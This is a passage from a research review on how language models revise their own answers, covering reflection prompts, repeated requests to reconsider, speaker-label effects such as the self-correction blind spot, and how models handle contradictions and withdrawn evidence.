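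In a second experiment, the researchers changed both the role they gave the model and the request. When they described the model as an agent that identifies mistakes and asked it to check whether the answer was wrong, it rejected 17.0 per cent of its right answers and 37.3 per cent of its wrong ones, and accuracy fell from 64.1 to 59.9 per cent. When they described it as an agent that verifies correctness, it rejected only 0.3 per cent of right answers and 4.0 per cent of wrong ones, and accuracy was 65.0 per cent. With a balanced prompt, which asked whether the answer was wrong or correct, it rejected 1.2 per cent of right answers and 8.3 per cent of wrong ones, and accuracy was 65.2 per cent. The fault-finding prompt lowered accuracy more on GSM8K, from 82.5 to 64.3 per cent.

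Liu and colleagues conclude that language models cannot distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Their figures support a weaker claim, because on MMLU the model rejected wrong answers at least twice as often as right ones under all three wordings. The wording seems mainly to affect how readily the model rejects any answer, right or wrong. With the verifying prompt, the model kept 99.7 per cent of its right answers and 96 per cent of its wrong ones, so it was extremely consistent but corrected almost nothing.

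Making a prompt more conservative does not always help. Zhang gave 11 open-weight models the same BoolQ questions with their first answers held fixed, and varied only the instruction, from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to switch. All five instructions lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it least, even compared with the two that favoured keeping the answer, although Zhang reports no error ranges. The neutral instruction still leaned towards keeping the answer, because it told models to do so unless the passage clearly contradicted it. In Tao and colleagues' film-rating test, a neutral prompt also reduced the harm without removing it.

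After Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced nearly all of its Codenames clues, Stav and colleagues suggested that a very high revision rate can indicate a problem with the prompt.

### Fixed formats and protected text

Constrained decoding forces a reflection into a set format by blocking every token that would break it. Zhou (2026) tested this in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, using the Reflexion method, in which a model retries a question after writing a reflection. The model reflected in free text in one condition, and in the other it had to choose one of five error types and write a correction rule. The types were looking in the wrong place, missing the link between two facts, inventing facts, reasoning badly, and giving a right answer in the wrong format.

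The fixed form lowered accuracy from 50 to 38 per cent on 100 questions. With it, the model missed 23 questions that it had answered correctly with free-text reflection and correctly answered 11 that it had missed, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). In the first round, it chose "formatting mismatch" as the diagnosis 96 times out of 100, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis on every permitted attempt. Zhou argues that satisfying the form used up capacity the model needed for reasoning.

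But the diagnosis was sometimes correct. One question asked over how many centuries a dwelling had been built, and the grader rejected "Three" because it expected "three centuries". When reflecting in free text, the model correctly noted that its answer was right, then submitted "Three" again and failed. With the fixed form, it wrote a rule to answer "Three centuries" and passed. Zhou acknowledges that strict grading probably made formatting errors unusually common among the failures. Zhou also chose the questions by how free-text reflection had performed on them, which may have favoured free text. The model was told each time that its attempt had failed, so the experiment compares two ways of using outside feedback.

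Another example shows how requiring a diagnosis can lead a model to report an error it didn't make. Asked whether Lawson or American Music Club had more members, the model correctly answered "Lawson", but the system marked the attempt as a failure. The model then reported a retrieval error on the form and wrote that American Music Club probably had more members. Zhou presents this as the model finally reaching the deeper problem, but the explanation pointed to the wrong band. On its next attempt, the model ignored the explanation, answered "Lawson" again and passed.

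Asking a model to locate its error can do similar harm. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that when models were given their own guess about the error's location, the share of wrong answers they fixed fell from 26.8 to 15.5 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1 to 12.8 per cent for a Claude model. Tyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a correct location helps. The likely reason for the difference is that a wrong location leads the model to revise a sound step.

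A prompt's format can also protect the parts of an answer that are already right. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a format for CL-Bench, a test in which models must apply long, unfamiliar documents such as rulebooks. Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements each, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them, so a revision that fixes one requirement but breaks another gains nothing. Nearly half of the failed answers from Qwen3.5-4B missed three requirements or fewer.

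ContextGuard first has the model write a draft, with a reminder of the original instructions added to the prompt. The model then makes four lists about the draft: constraints it labels as satisfied, facts it labels as confirmed, information it may have missed, and content that may be wrong. Finally, it revises the draft, treating the last two lists as repairs to make and the first two as material to leave alone. Depending on the type of task, further checks look for typical faults, such as steps in the wrong order. The software discards the revision if it departs too far from the draft.

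Jin and colleagues' full method raised the share of tasks solved from 9.64 to 13.85 per cent, or from about 183 to 263 of 1,899 tasks. One round of Self-Refine, which has no protected lists telling the model what to leave alone, reached 10.48 per cent. When Jin and colleagues removed parts of their method in turn, the score was 11.06 per cent without the protected lists and 10.53 per cent without any structured audit. Most of the audit's benefit therefore came from the lists. On the larger Qwen3.5-9B, the full method raised the score from 10.43 to 15.80 per cent.

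Not all of these gains are evidence of better self-assessment. The checks for typical faults give the model hints that its first prompt lacked, and removing these checks lowered the score to 12.84 per cent. The main comparison also leaves out a procedure that uses the same amount of computation to write several fresh drafts. "Confirmed" means only that the same model judged the material to be right, so the protected lists help preserve any mistake it confirms.

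### Repeating the request

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) followed each model's initial answer with "Think again" nine times, adding no information. On mathematics questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 40.7 per cent correct to 30.1 at its lowest point, and GPT-4.1-nano fell from 30.3 to 24.6. As a control, they gave Gemini 500 of the questions again nine times without "Think again". Its accuracy moved by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the phrase seems to account for most of its loss.

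They described the process with two probabilities. Let s be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong in the next round, f the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, and aₜ the accuracy after round t. Then

aₜ₊₁ = (1 − s) aₜ + f (1 − aₜ).

If s and f stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches

a* = f / (s + f),

and its distance from a* is multiplied by 1 − s − f in each round. The starting accuracy does not appear in a*. A model that begins above this level gets worse with repetition, and one that begins below it improves. GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and gained roughly 2 points. He and colleagues point out that random switching can produce such a rise, because someone guessing among a handful of options would be right more than 10 per cent of the time.

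The long-run figures are projections and can be rough. For Gemini with "Are you sure?", the formula predicts an eventual accuracy of 25.8 per cent, but the lowest accuracy observed over the ten turns was 36.4 per cent. Accuracy can also stay steady at a* while individual answers keep changing, as long as equally many turn from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Prose can settle more literally. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference ten times each, asking for clearer writing with the same technical content. They measured each change by edit distance, the share of characters that must be altered to turn one version into the next. At the default temperature, the average change in round t, counting the first as zero, closely followed

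Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070.

The change was about 6.6 per cent in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 1.6 in the third, and it levelled off at about 0.7. At temperature zero, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94 per cent did so at some point, but only 56 per cent were unchanged in the last round, so some had started changing again.

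Most of these revisions may have been worthwhile. A separate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared versions of ten abstracts and chose the tenth revision every time, with no loss of technical meaning. The task favoured this result because the facts were already in the draft and only the writing had to improve. By contrast, *FinLFQA* (2025) tested long financial answers and found that every model produced worse answers when it repeatedly refined them on its own feedback than when it wrote them in one go.

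When the first answer contains a mistake, repeated reflection may produce smaller and smaller edits without correcting it. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran 144 ten-round sequences with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In the half that relied on self-critique alone, the average edit distance fell by 55 per cent, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, while accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly. In the other half, the model received one outside check in round three, such as a calculation or a factual lookup, and the edit distance then rose from 0.148 to 0.190.

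The experiment is too small and indirect to support DeVilling's claim of a structural limit on correction without outside evidence. The arithmetic and code tasks account for only 36 of the sequences that relied on self-critique. The prompt told models to improve the answer without adding new information, which already encourages rewording. Edit distance measures changes in wording, so it can be expected to rise somewhat when new text arrives, whether or not the answer improves. Many sequences also never fully settled. By DeVilling's main criterion, only 9 of the 24 GPT-4o-mini sequences reached a plateau.

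One objection is that the models were simply approaching their preferred phrasing, as GPT-5.5 did with the abstracts. DeVilling replies in a shorter account, *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, that correctness should then have risen. That does not follow, because a model can prefer one phrasing of a wrong answer. The more modest finding that wording can stabilise while an error remains fits the results well and needs no special theory.

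### Repeated moral self-correction

*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated requests to make answers less biased or offensive. The researchers gave Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the beginning of a sentence and asked for a non-toxic ending. In each later round, they asked for an ending less toxic than the last. Toxicity fell and levelled off, on average within six rounds. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes, performance reached its best level in the first round and stayed there.

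The researchers propose a mechanism with three steps. First, the instruction activates a moral concept in the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. The active concept then reduces the model's uncertainty about what to write. As a result, its outputs vary less and its performance settles. To measure the concept, the researchers trained a simple classifier on toxic and non-toxic comments, then calculated how closely the hidden states matched the direction that separated the two. They measured uncertainty by how much the possible endings differed in meaning.

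The measures of uncertainty and of the concept both levelled off as the rounds went on. The researchers then picked two rounds at random from a conversation and used the change in the concept to predict whether uncertainty had risen or fallen, and were right 83 per cent of the time. This does not show that one causes the other. Both measures tend to move in a consistent direction over the rounds, so a classifier could do well just by working out which round came later.

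In the more informative experiment, the researchers switched to asking for a more toxic ending in rounds 2, 5 and 8. The hidden states shifted towards toxicity immediately, even when the researchers had asked for the opposite in every earlier round. If those rounds had built up a settled preference for inoffensive text, the later requests should have had less effect. This suggests that the stable performance depended on the model receiving the same kind of instruction each time.

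The BBQ result is also limited because the study used only questions whose context gives no basis for choosing a person. The correct answer was always "unknown", so a model could get a perfect score by giving that answer every time. A model that responds to evidence would still name someone when the context clearly identified them, but the study did not test this.

Another paper with the same first author, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models that improve their answers can also recognise the improvement. On the same kind of BBQ questions, intrinsic self-correction raised Mistral-7B's score on age stereotypes from 58.6 to 87.0 per cent. But when asked which group a stereotype targeted, the model did worse on four of six kinds of bias with the self-correction conversation in its context than without it.

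Liu, Qi and colleagues also showed the model two of its own sentence endings from the same conversation and asked which was less toxic. Its accuracy was lower than the share of conversations in which self-correction had reduced toxicity. They infer that the improvement comes from shallow associations, not sensitivity to moral differences. But the two figures are hard to compare, because two endings picked at random may be almost equally toxic, while the success rate compares the first ending with the last. The stereotype result is better evidence that a model can give more acceptable answers without becoming better at identifying what was wrong with its earlier ones.

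### Why different starting answers matter

A conversation may settle on "1900 was not a leap year" for several reasons. The model may tend to produce that answer under a wide range of instructions, so repeated review leads back to it. The particular instruction used may make that answer more likely. Or the answer may persist because it was there at the start and each new reply copies the last.

Starting the same question from different answers can help show whether the first answer determines the final one. A researcher could write one opening reply that says "yes" and another that says "no", with explanations of similar length and quality, and put each through the same rounds of review. The opening reply affects the result if each set of conversations keeps the answer it began with, but not if both sets end at "no". The repeated-review experiments on questions with right answers could not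 make this comparison because they began from the model's own first attempt.

The number of rounds also affects the result. Suppose a model answering a yes-or-no question rejects its answers at the rates Llama-3 8B showed on MMLU, that these rates stay constant, and that every rejection switches the answer. With the verifying prompt, a wrong answer then has a 4 per cent chance of changing in each round and a right one a 0.3 per cent chance. After ten rounds, 98 per cent of conversations that began with the right answer are right, compared with 33 per cent of those that began with the wrong one. Both groups look stable because few answers change in any one round, but the outcome still depends heavily on the starting answer.

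With the fault-finding prompt, a wrong answer has a 37.3 per cent chance of changing in each round, and a right answer has a 17 per cent chance. After ten rounds, answers that started wrong and answers that started right are equally likely to be right, at about 69 per cent, though individual answers keep switching.

Even if every starting answer leads to the same stable result, the instruction may be the cause, because it was the same in every conversation. The researcher therefore also has to vary the wording. If the model settles on "no" from both starting points under fault-finding, verifying and neutral prompts, a disposition of the model becomes the more likely explanation. If the result changes with the prompt, as it did when Zephyr-7B was asked for more toxic text, the repeated instruction caused much of the result.

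## Whose answer it appears to be: visible earlier answers and speaker labels

A model's earlier answer can affect its next one even when the question stays the same. Researchers have tested this by hiding the earlier answer and by moving the same mistake from the model's turn to the user's. Models tend to keep an answer when it appears in the context as their own, and they correct a mistake more readily when it seems to come from someone else.

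### Hiding the earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models for the latitude of a city and gave two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. After the model answered, they repeated the exchange in a second prompt, with the model's first answer either shown or replaced by "xx", and asked for a final answer.

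The second prompt also described advice from another language model. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer replaced by "xx", and the prompt gave its accuracy as 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could choose its answer and accuracy. Two ways of presenting the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy make 36 conditions. The main model tested, Google's small open model Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions once in each condition.

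The researchers did not ask the model how confident it was. They used the scores xᵢ that it computes for each option before the software picks a token:

confidence in option i = exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/τ).

They set the constant τ to 3.3 to match confidence to accuracy as closely as possible, so that answers given at 0.8 confidence were right about 80 per cent of the time. Measuring confidence this way adds nothing to the context, so when the first answer is hidden, the model has no record of what it chose or how confident it was, whereas a person in the same experiment would remember.

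Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was shown. These figures are averages over the three kinds of advice, which had very different effects.

| Advice | Answers changed, first answer hidden (per cent) | Answers changed, first answer shown (per cent) | Confidence above or below the ideal, hidden | Confidence above or below the ideal, shown |
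|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | near 0 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0 | 39.2 | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The 12 per cent follows from the other hidden-answer figures and the overall average. It is close to a resampling baseline, because the model had neither its old answer nor any advice to go on. With the first answer shown and no advice, Gemma never changed its answer in 12,000 trials, and its confidence in that answer was 0.21 too high. Showing a line such as "My answer is b" removed all the ordinary variation but gave the model no reason to be more confident. The model would therefore have looked perfectly consistent to a user who asked twice in one conversation, but not to one who asked in two separate conversations.

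Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying the visible answer. They asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 per cent of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8 per cent of its own, so it was still processing the question. But this question was trivial, and copying could play a larger part when the model is unsure of the answer, such as a city's latitude.

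They also tested whether text in the context simply outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. They invented cities and listed 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the earlier answer were in the context. The gap remained, with answers changing 33.2 per cent of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and 17.2 per cent when it was shown.

The gap disappeared when the prompt said that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. Gemma then changed 31.3 per cent of answers when they were hidden and 33.2 per cent when they were visible. Kumaran and colleagues infer a drive for self-consistency that applies only to the model's own answers. More cautiously, the effect may depend on whom the prompt names as the author, since the model has no other record of who wrote the answer. This may also help explain why models revised so freely in the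 experiments by Tao and colleagues, whose original prompt attributed every earlier answer to "another annotator".

### The weight of opposing advice

Seeing its own answer makes the model hold on to it, but disagreement has a strong effect in the other direction. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's confidence with that of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80 per cent confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time says a. The ideal confidence in b is then

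(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

An ideal reasoner would keep answer b but with less confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal reasoner would when the adviser disagreed, and 1.10 times as much when the adviser agreed. When the answer was shown, the ratio for disagreement was 2.0, after correcting for the extra confidence that comes from seeing the answer.

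Some of this asymmetry arises because confidence that starts at 0.8 has more room to fall than to rise. In the example above, if a model counted every piece of advice twice, its confidence would move 2.2 times as far as it ideally should after disagreement and 1.5 times as far after agreement. The observed gap is wider, so the model seems to give opposing advice extra weight.

The clearest sign that Gemma gave advice too much weight is how it responded to an adviser who was right half the time. On a two-option question, such advice provides no information. Yet when its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched to the adviser's answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

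In the hidden condition, however, the model could not tell from the prompt that the adviser disagreed with it, so it was following a suggestion over its own knowledge rather than giving way to a contradiction. Only the trials with a visible first answer involved an open contradiction, and in those Gemma switched 39.2 per cent of the time. Its average confidence was only 0.09 above the ideal, because the opposing effects of the visible answer and the advice largely cancelled out. A model can look reasonable on average because two errors offset each other, and a change in context that removes one will expose the other.

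GPT-4o showed both tendencies. The early reasoning model o1-preview also kept answers more often when they were visible, but its probabilities were not available for the comparison with Bayes' rule. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and co-authors published a later version, *Competing Biases Underlie Overconfidence and Underconfidence in LLMs*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It keeps both findings and reports that they extend from factual questions to reasoning tasks.

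### Moving a mistake to another speaker

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake either in the model's own turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model answered. In a simple example, the question is 1 + 1 and the mistake is "The answer is 3."

The benchmark, which Tsui revised in 2026, has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui tested 14 open models without a reasoning mode, or with it switched off, and measured how often they reached the right final answer. The gap between the two conditions is what Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot:

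blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the error is in the user's turn and 28 per cent when it is in the model's own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65, or 65 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent over the 14 models and three sets of questions.

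| Average accuracy (per cent) | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Error in the model's turn, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

The same models usually corrected the same errors when a user made them, so lack of knowledge cannot explain results like these. The gap varied greatly between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 per cent of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models that Tsui tested separately, had an average blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

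The two conditions differ in position in the turn as well as in speaker. A user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 seems to be inviting a check, and the model has to write something in reply. "The answer is 3" looks like a finished answer in the model's own turn, and the most likely next token may be the one that ends the turn. Tsui acknowledges that role and position change together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

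It also measures the effect of role more than that of authorship, because the model did not write the planted errors. Tsui therefore ran a smaller test with mistakes that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made themselves and left uncorrected. When a user's message contained the same mistakes, the models corrected 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them, depending on the model and the source of the questions. These results cannot be used to calculate a blind spot, because the test includes only mistakes that the model had failed to correct in its own turn.

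Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch. That bound may be too high, since a fresh attempt at the same questions would also produce some right answers. The 64.5 per cent is not an estimate of how many everyday mistakes a change of speaker would fix.

### The effect of "Wait"

Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The word keeps the model's turn open and makes rechecking the natural continuation, even though it contains no information about the mistake.

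Tsui traces the effect to training data. In five widely used collections of example conversations, the typical example contained none of the words that usually introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 of these words in one and 170 in the other. Training mainly on polished answers gives a model few examples of a mistake being corrected within the same turn.

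Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it can show only the benefit of "Wait". A model that rejected everything it had written would do well on it. "Wait" could also lead models to abandon correct answers, as fault-finding prompts and "Think again" can. The 89.3 per cent therefore shows how easily a word can trigger correction, but not how much the word would improve a model's answers overall.

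To test whether training data explained the blind spot, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. This reduced the blind spot by 76.0 per cent. On the school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy after an error in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent. More than 98 per cent of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general tendency to correct itself.

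However, the model's accuracy in correcting users' errors also fell, from 65.2 to 55.6 per cent in school mathematics and from 79.7 to 67.8 per cent on the trivial questions. The blind spot is a ratio, so this decline makes the improvement look larger than it was. Without the decline, the blind spot in school mathematics would have fallen from 97 per cent to 44 rather than 35.

Changing the context can have as large an effect as changing the weights through training. Qwen3-32B's reasoning and ordinary modes use the same weights but differ in how the software formats the input. In the ordinary mode, the model reached the right answer after 4.5 per cent of the errors planted in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3 per cent, and the reasoning mode raised it to 89.4 per cent.

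### A direction in the hidden states

Tsui also looked for the speaker's role in the model's hidden states. At the last token of each planted error, Tsui recorded the hidden state h with the error in the model's turn and again with it in the user's message, then averaged the difference over all N errors:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ,model − hᵢ,user).

Tsui subtracted a multiple of d from the model's hidden state while the model processed an error in its own turn. This moves the hidden state towards what it would be if the user had made the error, without changing the text. With a multiple of 3, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9. With a multiple of 5, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 19.0 to 60.8 per cent, while the random change left it at 19.2. Tsui had calculated d from school mathematics alone, but subtracting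 it also raised Llama's accuracy on the other two sets of questions. With the largest multiple, Llama sometimes wrote the label for a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if the user had written the preceding text.

This is good evidence that the representation of the speaker affects whether these models correct an error. That representation is only part of the explanation, because neither model became as accurate on school mathematics as it was when the user made the error. The highest setting also lowered Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions from its peak of 48.6 per cent to 27.3 per cent. "Wait" barely moved the hidden states along d, so it seems to work in a different way. Tsui ran these experiments on only two small models.

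### Correcting an error without mentioning it

Part of the blind spot might disappear if the model were explicitly asked to check its work. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning and asked it in every condition to audit the work. In the comparison conditions, they also presented an exact copy of the false step as a user's message, a tool's output, or a stored memory in the system message. They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each, and counted only replies that named and rejected the false step.

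Llama-3.3-70B rejected the false step in none of the 30 mathematics problems when the step appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It rejected the step in 60 per cent of them when a copy came from the user and in 87 per cent when the copy was labelled as a memory, but in only 3 per cent when it was labelled as a tool's output. GPT-4o's rejection rate rose from 40 to 90 per cent with a copy from the user. At least one of the labels significantly increased the rejection rate in 10 of the 12 combinations.

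However, the models did not reach more correct final answers. They had often worked out the correct result without mentioning the false step, so the label mainly changed whether they mentioned the error. Counting only the corrections a model mentions would therefore miss many of them.

The comparison has a weakness because the copy both repeats the false claim and gives it a new label. Chen and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-72B by setting the copy apart with brackets or other markers that named no speaker. The markers alone produced part of the increase, and the label added the rest. Presenting the claim as a separate item that the model can accept or reject may itself help.

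### When early guesses stay in the conversation

The experiments described so far used one earlier answer or one planted mistake. In a real conversation, a model may repeat a mistake over several turns while new evidence arrives. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Cost of Conversation* with questions about short videos, such as "Which object in this video am I thinking of?" Each question came with two to seven true clues, for instance that the object collides with something blue. The model received 24 frames of the video at the start, and they stayed in the context throughout.

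Across 18 models and 10,023 questions, average accuracy was 50.0 per cent when all the clues came in one list and 39.3 per cent when they came one per turn. In the seven-turn conversations, the models named an answer in 87 per cent of first replies, although one clue usually left several answers possible.

The more times in a row models had given a wrong answer, the less often they abandoned it. They dropped it on the next turn 61.5 per cent of the time after stating it once, 44.4 per cent after two turns in a row, 32.9 per cent after three and 23.5 per cent after four or more. Suresh and colleagues point out that this decline is partly selection, because harder questions produce longer runs of wrong answers. A more direct measure is how often models repeated an answer that had fitted all the earlier clues after a new clue ruled it out. The 14 open models did so between 29 and 65 per cent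 of the time. The four closed models did so less often, from 14.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 29.4 per cent for GPT-4.1.

To find out whether the earlier replies were the cause, the researchers edited recorded conversations and had each model write only the last reply again. Deleting all the model's earlier replies raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points, even though those replies made up only about 1 per cent of the input, most of which was video. Replacing each reply with "Noted." also helped four of the six. One of the others, Kimi-VL-A3B, did much worse because it often copied "Noted." as its final answer.

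Planting answers had a much larger effect. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 44.6 per cent of the time with its own replies in the context, 15.7 per cent with a wrong answer planted in every earlier turn, and 92.7 per cent with the right one planted. GPT-4.1's accuracy ranged only from 46.0 to 59.1 per cent. The effect of an earlier answer therefore depends heavily on the model as well as on the text.

The harm came mainly from stating an answer. In a smaller test with 150 questions, replies containing plausible but empty analysis lowered accuracy no more than the reply "Noted." Replies that described the video falsely without naming an answer lowered accuracy in one of the three models. Replies that named a wrong answer lowered accuracy in all three, though GPT-4.1's drop could have been due to chance.

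The earlier replies also made the models' final answers depend less on the video. Suresh and colleagues greyed out either the frames that showed the relevant events or an equal number of other frames. When the models received all the clues at once, greying out the relevant frames lowered accuracy by an average of 15.0 points more than greying out the others. In the turn-by-turn conversations, the difference was only 5.7 points. It rose to 13.7 when the researchers deleted the model's replies, so the models had still been able to use the video.

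Instructions did not reliably work as well as deleting a model's earlier answers. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to ignore its earlier answers lowered its accuracy from 58.0 to 54.7 per cent on 300 conversations. Telling LLaVA-Video-7B that its latest answer was wrong raised its accuracy by 1 point on 100 questions, while removing its replies from the input raised it by 22. Other models gained about as much from the explicit correction as from deletion, but only someone who already knew that the answer was wrong could give that correction.

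In another edit, the researchers put the recorded conversation into a single message as a text transcript, so that the replies no longer appeared as the model's own turns. This helped two of the six models and made almost no difference to the others. The result seems to conflict with the experiment in which Gemma no longer tended to stick with an answer when it was attributed to another model, but a transcript normally still shows which lines were the model's, and a stated answer can influence the next reply whoever wrote it. The speaker label and the content of the answer probably both contribute, to degrees that vary with the model and the task.

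### What the ability to correct implies for consistency

These experiments support the elicitation reading in one important respect, because the ability to correct many of the errors was already in the weights. Moving an error to the user's message, adding "Wait" or shifting a hidden state can be enough to produce the right answer, though none of these changes teaches a model arithmetic. The video models also recovered much of their accuracy when their old guesses were removed, without being given any new clue. Whether a model uses the ability depends on what else is in the context and on who appears to have written it.

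That makes agreement within a single conversation weak evidence of a stable disposition. In the leap-year conversation, the model's explanation of the century rule stays in its own turn, and its later answer of 365 days may depend as much on where the explanation appears as on the rule. Gemma's answers about latitude never changed under the same conditions, but about one in eight changed when the earlier answer was hidden. A fairer test would remove the explanation, or attribute it to someone else, before asking about 1900 again. It should also include conversations in which the visible explanation is wrong, because a model that keeps whatever answer is in its own turn will look equally consistent whether the explanation is right or wrong.

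## Pointing out contradictions, challenging answers and withdrawing evidence

In the leap-year conversation, the user pointed out that two of the model's answers could not both be true. A user can also tell a model that it is wrong without giving a reason, or take back a fact the model relied on. Each case calls for a different response, and language models often change an answer when a rational reasoner would keep it.

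### What a rational reasoner would do

Giving up a belief is different from adopting its negation. Someone who gives up the belief that 1900 was a leap year no longer has a view on the matter, and would need further support to believe that it was a common year. The distinction comes from AGM theory, a formal account of belief change from 1985. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) applies it to language models.

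A contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is false, but not which one, so the reasoner has to compare the support for each. Suppose a half-remembered article says that 1900 was a leap year, and a calendar program gives February 1900 only 28 days. Articles of this kind are right 60 per cent of the time and the program is right 90 per cent of the time. If the two are independent and the reasoner knows nothing else, the chance that the program is right is

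(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

The reasoner should still believe the figure of 28 days, but slightly less firmly than before. If both sources were equally reliable, the reasoner should give up both statements and look for more evidence.

"You are wrong" is a piece of testimony, and its value depends on how well the speaker can detect errors. Suppose a model is right 65 per cent of the time, and users say this after 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. The chance that a challenged answer is right is then

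(0.65 × 0.2) / (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8) ≈ 0.32.

The model has good reason to check its work, but the user has not said what the right answer is. On a question with many possible answers, the original may still be the most likely one. If users say "You are wrong" equally often after right and wrong answers, the remark gives no information about whether the answer is right, and the model's confidence should stay at 65 per cent.

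When someone withdraws a premise, the reasoner should remove it and work out what the remaining evidence supports. Suppose a model has used both the Gregorian rule and a page in an almanac to conclude that 1900 had 365 days. If the user withdraws the page, the rule still supports the conclusion. The user has asked the model to stop relying on the page, but hasn't claimed that the page was false.

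### Which of two conflicting statements a model keeps

*Self-Contrast* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses contradictions between a model's own solutions to guide its review. The paper attributes poor reflection to the model's feedback on its own work, which was often overconfident or inconsistent between attempts. The method has a model solve a problem from several perspectives, compares the solutions, and turns the differences into a checklist for re-examining them. They report more accurate and stable reflection on reasoning and translation tasks. Unlike a general request to check, a specific disagreement indicates where to look. Because the method uses several attempts per problem, a majority vote is again the fair comparison.

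Logic alone does not determine which of two conflicting statements to drop. Under kernel revision, a formal theory, rejecting either is equally valid. The principle of losing as little information as possible favours keeping a general rule over a particular fact. However, participants in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) usually resolved an inconsistency by changing or discarding the rule. Changing the rule would be correct for someone who believes that every fourth year is a leap year and then learns that 1900 had 365 days, because the rule is wrong.

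Models seem to be influenced by features such as the order of statements and their stated confidence, which have little to do with how well each statement is supported. In an example from *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), the task was to question a model that could see a picture and find out whether a woman's jeans overlapped her boots or the boots overlapped the jeans. The model's answers contradicted each other. A human annotator switched from asking about overlap to asking what was near each item, and inferred that the jeans and boots were side by side. Two language models also noticed the contradiction, but they relied on the later or more confident answers and reached opposite conclusions.

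That is a single example, and the conflicting statements came from another model. Order can also have the opposite effect. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B was given one document that supported its original answer and one that opposed it, and was 3.5 per cent more likely to keep the answer if the supporting document came first. An experiment on a model's own contradictions should therefore present the two statements in both orders.

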